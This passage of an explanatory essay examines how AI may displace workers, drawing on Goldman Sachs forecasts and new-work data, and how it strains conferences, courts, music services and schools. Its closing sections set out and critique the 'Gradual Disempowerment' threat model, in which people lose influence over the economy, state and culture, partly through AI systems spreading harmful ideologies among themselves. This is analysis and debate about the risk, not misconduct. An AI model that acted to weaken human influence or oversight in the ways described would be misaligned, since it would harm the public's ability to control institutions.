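If every sector instead loses a tenth of its jobs, 100 people are again out of work, and the 900 remaining jobs again have to increase by 11.1 percent to employ them. But every employer who might hire them can now do its existing work with a tenth fewer people, so new jobs can come only from selling more or offering something new.

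| | One sector loses all its jobs | Every sector loses a tenth | Every sector loses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Jobs left | 900 | 900 | 500 |
| Growth needed to rehire everyone | 11.1% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Untouched sectors | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Losing a tenth of the jobs in every sector may well be easier on workers than losing all the jobs in one. Over ten years, a bank could shrink that much by not replacing people who retire, and anyone it did lay off could look for work in a field they knew. When a whole sector disappears, everyone who worked in it has to learn another trade.

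Job losses that hit every sector at once do the most damage when they are also deep. Suppose an economy has ten sectors with about 100 workers each. If every sector lost half its jobs within two years, the remaining employers would have to double their staff to rehire everyone. If the sectors lost half their jobs one at a time, each round would put about 50 people out of work, and the other nine sectors would have to grow by only 5 or 6 percent to hire them before the next round.

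### Where new kinds of work come from

New kinds of work could provide some of that growth. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, traced them using an index of job titles with which US Census Bureau staff classify people's answers. The staff add a title once enough people report it, as they did with "Airplane designer" in 1950 and "Technician, wind turbine" in 2010. By this measure, about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles added since 1940.

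Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) infers from this figure that technology created more than 85 percent of the jobs added since 1940, and uses that to argue that AI won't cause lasting unemployment. But the index doesn't record how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues had to assume that if a tenth of an occupation's titles were new, a tenth of its workers were in new work.

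The same team has since counted the workers directly, using what people wrote on their census forms. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 had titles introduced since 1970. The older method would have given about a third. It assumes that new occupations fill with workers immediately, so its error may be smaller over eight decades than over five. Only about a third of the people in new work had titles linked to technology. Others were in jobs such as conference planning, which arose more from changes in tastes and incomes.

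New kinds of work grew to 18.3 percent of employment over about five decades, which is less than 4 percent of employment per decade. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9 percent of workers in one decade. At the past pace, new kinds of work could therefore employ fewer than half of those displaced workers, and the rest would need jobs in existing kinds of work.

Automation doesn't create new work by itself. In a 2024 study, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of what workers do and what they produce. Inventions that resembled an occupation's tasks, such as an automatic mail-processing machine, reduced employment in that occupation and led to no new job titles. Inventions that improved or extended what an occupation produced, such as better solar power systems, led to new titles and more jobs. On this evidence, an AI that only did existing office work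 more cheaply would create few new occupations, while one that helped people offer new medical treatments might create many.

New work also goes disproportionately to young, well-educated people in cities. That should help graduates who can't find the job they trained for, but it is less likely to help a 55-year-old payroll clerk. Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in factories and offices and paid mid-level wages. Since then, new work for people without degrees has mostly been in low-paid personal and health services.

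### Displaced workers in the past

American telephone operators lost their jobs while most other work was unaffected. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical switching one city at a time, and the number of operators in each city fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that later generations of young women took other jobs, including as secretaries and in restaurants. The operators themselves were more likely to end up in lower-paid jobs or out of work, even though other sectors were hiring. AI can now also do much of the secretarial work that those younger women took up.

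The "China shock" was a larger case. Imports from China rose rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s and destroyed many factory jobs in American towns that made goods such as furniture and clothing. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that employment in the hardest-hit areas was still depressed in 2019, although the surge in imports had levelled off around 2010. Few affected workers had moved away. Autor and colleagues also found that the shock slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it hit.

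The China shock weakens the claim that workers recover as long as some sectors are untouched. Hospitals, schools and restaurants were hiring throughout those years, but often in other places or for people with other skills. A collapse confined to a few industries can therefore do damage that lasts for decades. AI might do less harm to individual towns, because much office work is in large cities with many kinds of employer. But if all those employers cut back together, a large city would offer less protection.

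Goldman Sachs economists also used surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans to study workers who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking. Over the next ten years, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of people who had lost other kinds of job (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*). Many moved into more routine work, because the technology that eliminated their jobs had also made their skills less valuable. Younger, urban and college-educated workers lost about half as much. Wages grew about 2 points more for people who retrained within three years, though they may have been more determined to begin with.

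Workers who have lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 are having similar trouble. In October, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that they took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people. Like unemployment claims, the survey leaves out graduates who have not yet been hired.

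Goldman Sachs also found that nearly three in four of these displaced workers ended up in jobs that were equally exposed to AI. This is the most direct evidence for Amodei's concern. A bookkeeper who becomes an insurance claims clerk has a new job, but perhaps only until AI can handle claims. The finding is weaker than it sounds, though, because people normally look for work similar to what they did before, and many exposed jobs may survive with different tasks. The bookkeeper's move would still have been worthwhile if AI took over claims work fifteen years after bookkeeping, but if it took only two years, the bookkeeper would have to find another new job.

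### Goldman Sachs' estimates of displacement

In August 2025, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers, with a range of 3 to 14 percent under different assumptions. By June 2026, it had raised its forecast to about 9 percent, or 15 million people over ten years. In both forecasts, it assumed that AI would eventually raise labour productivity by 15 percent.

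The bank's economist Joseph Briggs expects the economy to reabsorb these workers. On a Goldman Sachs podcast, he said that the US creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, so creating jobs 5 percent faster would be more than enough. Five percent of 30 million is 1.5 million a year, which over ten years is exactly the 15 million he expects AI to displace. If AI displaced them in three years, job creation would have to speed up by about 17 percent. The 30 million also includes many jobs that a former accountant couldn't do or couldn't afford to take.

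The pace matters just as much for unemployment. The bank estimates that each 1 percent gain in productivity from technology has historically raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of a June 2026 report. The effect usually disappears after two years. The table applies this rule to a 15 percent gain spread evenly over different periods.

| Time for the full gain | Productivity gain per year | Added unemployment, in percentage points |
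|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1.5% | 0.45 to 0.6 |
| Five years | 3% | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Three years | 5% | 1.5 to 2 |

The bank's own forecasts are close to these figures. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) projects an extra 0.6 points if the transition takes a decade. Briggs told California Insider in 2025 that displacing 7 percent of workers within one to three years would add 2 to 2.5 points, which he called "a pretty big macroeconomic shock".

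Even that is far below the 10 to 20 percent unemployment in Amodei's warning. By this rule, AI would have to increase productivity by roughly 15 to 19 percent in one year to raise unemployment from 4.2 percent to 10 percent. For Amodei's forecast to hold, therefore, companies would have to adopt AI extraordinarily fast, or AI would have to affect jobs much more than earlier technologies did.

Amodei may be right about the second, because Goldman Sachs bases its estimates on technologies that left people plenty of other work. It therefore assumes that displaced workers will have other jobs to go to, which Amodei disputes. The bank also earns fees from raising money for technology companies, so it has a commercial interest in how investors see AI. Its figures are most useful for judging what would happen if AI resembled past technologies.

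### How a recession could bring the layoffs together

Layoffs could come all at once even if AI learned different kinds of work years apart. Suppose AI becomes able to handle insurance claims in 2027, keep accounts in 2029 and review contracts in 2031. While business is good, managers may keep staff they no longer need, because layoffs are unpleasant and the company can afford the wages. If a recession comes in 2032, firms could lay off all three groups of workers within months of each other.

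Briggs' finding that routine jobs disappeared mainly in downturns fits this account. Lichtenberg reported that these jobs' share of employment did not recover after the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. In 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. If a recession raised unemployment by four points, employment in such an occupation would therefore fall by about an extra 16 percent. Briggs also found that a productivity gain raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.2 points more when unemployment was already rising.

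The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu had earlier linked the same pattern to "jobless recoveries", in which output recovers after a recession but employment lags. They found that most of the decline in routine jobs since the mid-1980s happened during recessions or soon after. When growth returned, firms had learned to manage without those workers.

Evidence from other countries supports this explanation less strongly. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 developed countries and found that employment had not generally recovered more slowly after the recent ones. Industries with more routine work or more robots did not recover more slowly either. Factory employment also tends to fall in any recession, so part of the American pattern may have little to do with automation. The evidence is good enough to treat bunched layoffs as a serious possibility, but not to predict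 them with confidence.

If layoffs did happen at the same time, displaced workers would be looking for jobs when the fewest employers were hiring. In Goldman Sachs' historical data, the extra time that people who lost jobs to technology spent unemployed, compared with other displaced workers, was about three weeks longer in recessions than in better times. Their extra risk of giving up on work altogether was 5 percentage points higher. Restaurants and building firms also cut back in recessions, so even sectors that AI had barely affected would have fewer jobs to offer.

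The labour market of late 2026 fits the first part of this account, in which firms keep the staff they have. Employers laid off only 1 percent of employees in September, and new claims for unemployment benefits were at a record low in early November. Goldman Sachs expects this to last another year before AI displaces more people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). But hiring is also weak. The number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The low number of layoffs this year is therefore consistent both with AI having little effect and with AI causing more layoffs later.

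### Cheaper goods and rising demand

Lower prices could also save jobs if they increased sales enough, as in the Jevons paradox. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimates that such gains, in jobs where AI helps workers, have offset part of the losses elsewhere, leaving a net drag of about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year.

Whether an occupation grows depends on its customers' price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If AI doubles output per worker and the price halves, employment changes by a factor of

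2^(e − 1)

where e is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises by about 41 percent, and with 0.5 it falls by 29 percent. Customers in the second case spend less in total on the product and can buy something else with the savings, which creates jobs elsewhere. This fails to help workers if AI also produces whatever they buy instead. It helps less, too, if the gains go mainly to company owners who save most of the money.

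An occupation can also grow while its pay falls, if technology takes over the tasks that needed the most expertise. In the Goldman Sachs podcast, Neil Thompson gives the example of taxi driving, where satellite navigation replaced drivers' knowledge of the streets. Services such as Uber now employ far more drivers than the old taxi trade did, but at lower wages. AI could open other occupations to displaced workers in the same way, while lowering pay for the people already in them.

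Building AI has created demand for workers. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the industry's trend, more than the 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI. But much of this work is for electricians and heating engineers, so a laid-off analyst would need months or years of training to do it. The work also ends when the building is finished.

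### Jobs where customers want a person

People may prefer a human teacher, nurse or waiter even when a machine could do the job. Acemoglu said in the same podcast that such jobs wouldn't be at serious risk until AI got better at social interaction and customers became more willing to accept it. This preference could protect a lot of work because it doesn't depend on AI's limitations.

These jobs would lose their protection if customers stopped preferring humans, and Acemoglu thinks younger people are already more open to dealing with AI. The jobs also depend on customers having money to spend. A laid-off lawyer may still prefer a human fitness coach but can no longer afford one, so these jobs offer displaced workers little security when many well-paid people lose their jobs at the same time.

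There may also be too few jobs for displaced workers to move into. Goldman Sachs points out that a million Americans now work in pet care, nail salon, tutoring and athletic coaching jobs that emerged over the past 30 years. In its ten-year forecast, fifteen times as many people would need new jobs. Hospitals and care homes could employ far more people than nail salons, but much of their growth depends on public spending.

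### Comparative advantage

Amodei doubts that comparative advantage would keep wages up, but it would protect people as long as the computing power needed to replace them had more valuable uses. Suppose an hour of AI time can do ten hours of a tutor's work. If drug companies will pay $500 for that hour, using it for tutoring also costs $500, so a human tutor can charge up to $50 an hour. If computing power becomes so plentiful that an hour of AI time costs $5, the tutor can charge no more than 50 cents an hour.

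As in Restrepo's model, workers can't earn more than it would cost to replace them with AI, so comparative advantage stops protecting wages once that cost is very low. Minimum wage laws would then leave workers unemployed rather than poorly paid, since no employer could legally hire the tutor for 50 cents an hour.

Goldman Sachs' optimistic forecast has a similar condition. Faster, Please!'s *Don’t expect an AI job apocalypse* largely agrees with the bank, but notes that the forecast requires people to keep a competitive advantage in some part of production. They clearly have one now, in physical work and in much work that depends on judgement. If AI and robots took it away within a few years, past job creation would be a poor guide. Acemoglu also warned that no general law of economics makes job creation keep up with job losses, although he expects net losses of less than 2 to 4 percent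 over the next five years.

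## Effects on schools, courts, publishing and other institutions

AI could disrupt many institutions without replacing anyone who works in them. Conferences that select research papers, courts that hear lawsuits and teachers who mark essays have all relied on writing taking effort. The same chatbot removes most of that effort for all three kinds of writing. This affects institutions even if they don't adopt AI themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect courts to adopt AI slowly, but courts can already receive lawsuits written by it.

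### What effort used to do

Effort kept numbers down, because people applied only if they thought they had a reasonable chance. Suppose that success is worth V hours of someone's time and applying takes c hours. Applying is then worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than

c / V

If success is worth 100 hours and an application takes 20, only people with a better than 20 percent chance should apply. If AI cuts the work to one hour, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough.

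Some of the extra applications would be good. Suppose 100 people each have a 50 percent chance of meeting an institution's standard, and another 900 each have a 5 percent chance. Before AI, only the first 100 apply, and about 50 meet the standard. With AI, all 1,000 apply, and about 95 meet it. The institution gets nearly twice as many good applications, but it has to read ten times as many applications in total.

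Effort was also evidence about the person who made it. The table lists what people could infer from that effort and what might replace it as evidence.

| Work | What the effort suggested | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The author understands the problem | A talk, or questions from experts |
| Song | Someone cared enough to record it | Listeners' choices |
| Lawsuit | The plaintiff takes the claim seriously | Earlier screening by a judge |
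| School essay | The student has read and thought about the subject | A supervised or spoken exam |
| Job application | The applicant wants this particular job | An interview or a trial task |

Most of the replacements take more of the institution's time, so AI moves work from applicants to the people who judge them.

### Research conferences

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. For 2027, the programme committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. It limited each author to five papers, but the conference's public list still contains 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members, compared with about 8 if there were 800 papers.

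Submissions also rose by 50 percent at SODA and 66 percent at ITCS, two other conferences that cover theoretical computer science. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. AI use can't account for all of this growth because, as ICLR points out, much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could contribute much to it.

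STOC's committee also worries that a paper may no longer show that its author understands the work. An author can use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it, and might then be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. The new rules therefore require authors to give their names, make their papers public and disclose substantial use of AI. STOC also asks for a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. The video restores some of the effort that AI has removed and is hard to fake without understanding the result, though an AI could write the script.

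The conferences are trying different rules. STOC lets reviewers use AI to support their own judgement, while AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, forbids them to generate reviews with it. ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. In 2026, about a fifth of its submissions had no author qualified to review. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest about half as often as papers by committee members. But some were excellent, so a limit on newcomers will also keep out some good work.

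Screening out weak papers would solve only part of the problem. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences. If so, an accepted paper is weaker evidence of its author's ability than it used to be, and universities rely on such papers when they hire. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, in addition to any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

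### Music uploads

The streaming service Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 50,000 a day that November, according to Music Business Worldwide. Wendel (2026), writing for Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that the figure was nearly 90,000 by October 2026 and that these tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days.

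People hardly listen to AI-generated music. It accounts for 1 to 3 percent of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85 percent of those streams fraudulent in 2025. At that rate, genuine plays would be only about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

A song's success depends on listeners choosing it, so a ninefold rise in uploads has changed much less than a similar rise would at a conference, where someone has to read every paper. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, so people are less likely to come across them. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97 percent of people could not tell two AI songs from a human one, so the quality of their music may not protect human musicians. If a service recommended AI music freely, its customers might play far more of it.

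### Lawsuits by people without lawyers

The number of people who sue without a lawyer in American federal courts has risen sharply. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million civil cases from the fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed 11.3 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9 percent afterwards. Their share was almost flat before the release, then rose by about 3 percentage points a year, reaching 22.3 percent in the summer of 2025.

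The total number of cases grew by only 2.9 percent. Suits by people without lawyers rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while suits by people with lawyers fell slightly. The mix of cases therefore changed more than the number, although a judge may need longer for a case when nobody on one side knows the procedure.

Cohen-Sasson analysed 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, for signs of AI. They came from two large categories that included civil rights. The measure combined even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that AI uses unusually often. The share of complaints with strong signs of AI rose by 9.8 percentage points compared with the years before ChatGPT.

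That is too little to explain the whole increase. If suits without lawyers had stayed at 4,152 a quarter, there would have been 35 percent fewer of them after ChatGPT's release. The extra AI-like complaints would account for less than a third of that difference, even if none of the people who filed them would otherwise have sued. AI's true share could be higher, because the measure misses people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves. The study shows that the two trends coincided but does not establish that AI caused the rise in lawsuits.

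AI seems to have made complaints look better without making them more successful. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote without a court form, those with signs of AI contained about 37 percent more legal citations for their length. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints with signs of AI, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. Plaintiffs rarely won in either group, and the difference in win rates was too small to be meaningful. But if 55 percent more people sue and the win rate stays constant, 55 percent more people will win. Some of them may have had good claims they could not have put into legal language on their own.

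State courts and courts in other countries report similar pressure. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 cases brought by people without lawyers to judges in 2025–26, up from 477 the year before, though its figures do not link the rise to AI (EconoTimes, *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants*, 2026).

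Judges have begun to complain openly about AI filings, including some from lawyers. An appeal judge in British Columbia warned in October that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) describes three Florida judges rebuking a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments".

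### Essays, job applications and election ads

AGI could affect schools without changing the number of essays students hand in. If students have AGI write their essays, teachers may no longer be able to tell from the essays what the students know. Universities and employers that rely on the grades would then have the same problem.

Schools already know how to run supervised exams, so they could quickly replace some essays with exams. Checking longer pieces of work takes more time. A teacher with 120 students would need 20 hours to speak to each of them for ten minutes about a single essay. Rules may also lag behind practice. In the EU survey of public sector workers, far more people in education used AI than said their organisation had adopted it.

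AI could weaken job applications both as a filter, because the effort of applying limits how many people apply, and as evidence about the applicant. Someone with ten hours a week can send ten tailored applications if each takes an hour, or a hundred if AI cuts that to six minutes. If every applicant does this and the number of vacancies stays the same, employers receive ten times as many applications for each job. They may then rely more on personal recommendations or past employers, which would hurt young people who have neither.

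Kaymak found that people in exposed occupations take longer to find work. This is usually taken as a sign that employers need fewer of them, but overloaded recruiters could be part of the reason, since they could slow hiring even when demand for workers is unchanged. The two explanations have different remedies, and unemployment data alone can't distinguish between them.

In politics, AI has so far changed how campaigns make advertisements more than how many they can show, because cheaper production doesn't remove the main limit, the cost of putting ads in front of voters. By one count, campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). The multiple is so large because the 2024 figure was at most about $62,000.

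More seriously, a video is no longer good evidence that a politician said something. In some political ads, AI merely replaced stock footage, but one ad showed a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that by 11 October researchers had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose it.

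### Which institutions adapted

Deezer adapted fastest. It had software to detect AI tracks at the beginning of 2025, began labelling them that June and plans to let users hide them by the end of 2026. STOC changed its rules within one annual cycle, before the deadline for the 2027 papers. Neither stopped the growth in submissions, but Deezer has largely kept AI tracks away from listeners. STOC won't know whether its new rules work until the committee has judged the papers.

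Courts have had longer to react, since suits without lawyers began rising soon after ChatGPT's release, but they have less freedom to change. A conference can limit everyone to five papers, but a court can't turn away a person's sixth valid claim, and it may need approval from lawmakers or higher courts to change its procedures. State schools also have to teach everyone, and often can't choose their own exams. So although slow adoption of AI usually protects workers, the public institutions that are slowest to change their rules may be the most disrupted.

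Some institutions have also changed more deeply than others. Research publishing and school assessment have changed most deeply, because a good paper or essay is now weaker evidence that its author understands the subject, regardless of how many are submitted. Hiring may have changed as deeply, but there is less evidence for this. At Deezer, mostly the volume of uploads has changed. Courts are in between, because many more people now sue without a lawyer, but judges still decide cases in much the same way.

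### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Conferences and courts worked partly because they could rely on human effort. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the economy, culture and the state have served people fairly well because all three needed people's work and thought. If AI supplied both, people could lose influence over all three, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

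People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them just by being needed, which Kulveit and colleagues think is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that doesn't need people. In the economy, for example, companies pay workers, who spend their wages on what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and workers receive about 60 percent of GDP. If companies paid for AI instead of labour, households would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to produce what households want.

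Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil revenue, which can more easily ignore its citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and that restraint might disappear if AI did their jobs.

Culture has depended on people to create and pass on ideas. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could spread such an ideology to each other, it might survive no matter how much it harmed people.

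People might hope that a healthy government would restrain the economy, or that voters would restrain the government. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why these checks could fail:

- Influence between the systems can work against people as easily as for them. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes for decades.
- Using one system to repair another can overload it. If a government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, it would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them.
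- The same incentives exist everywhere. A company, a ministry and a lonely person can each gain from replacing a human with an AI, without intending to weaken anyone's influence.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence in one of the three systems to spread to the others, so the effects could be broad even if AI reached companies decades before it reached governments. Their argument is therefore compatible with slow diffusion, and it gives little support to the view that everything would change within a few years.

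### Objections to the argument

Some critics reply that people would still own the companies and the computers, so income that stopped going to workers would go to owners, and governments could tax it. In the earlier example, where wages total $20 trillion and computing earns $180 trillion, a tax of about 11 percent on computing's earnings would raise enough to double workers' incomes. But governments might no longer have a reason to collect that money and share it out.

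According to this objection, a small group of owners and officials is more likely to gain power over everyone else. Those people would have strong reasons to stop AI from taking away their own influence, and they would get plenty of warning if their AI systems were honest. This seems a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but most people could still lose it. The reply also depends on developers being able to make AI reliably honest. Kulveit and colleagues think that even if each AI system did as it was told, their combined effect could be a society nobody wanted.

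Critics also doubt that AI would take over culture while people still had money to spend and could choose what to read or listen to. Deezer's figures fit this objection, since AI-generated music makes up about half of uploads on peak days but only a few percent of streams. However, Deezer's rules helped produce that result, and a company that earned more from AI music might choose different rules.

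In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that the account by Kulveit and colleagues is too mechanical, because it describes many ways in which one loss of influence causes another but none in which people notice and push back. Jedlička argues that new technologies have always provoked conflict, organised opposition and changes of course. Countries would also respond differently, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

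The new rules at STOC and Deezer are small examples of people resisting AI, and both came quickly. But neither organisation had much to lose by restricting it. A company that kept its human staff while competitors replaced theirs might go out of business, and a country might fear that its army would fall behind a rival's. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest where competition is fierce, and weaker for schools, courts and conferences, which can tolerate some inefficiency.

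Jedlička also describes how expectations could disrupt many institutions at once before AGI exists. A sound bank fails if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. In the same way, students might abandon professions they expect AI to take over, employers might stop training people for them, and voters might demand drastic laws. Expectations can spread through every sector within months, far faster than organisations can rebuild their work around AI. This would not require AI to be equally good at every job, only for people to believe that it soon will be. Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely this is.
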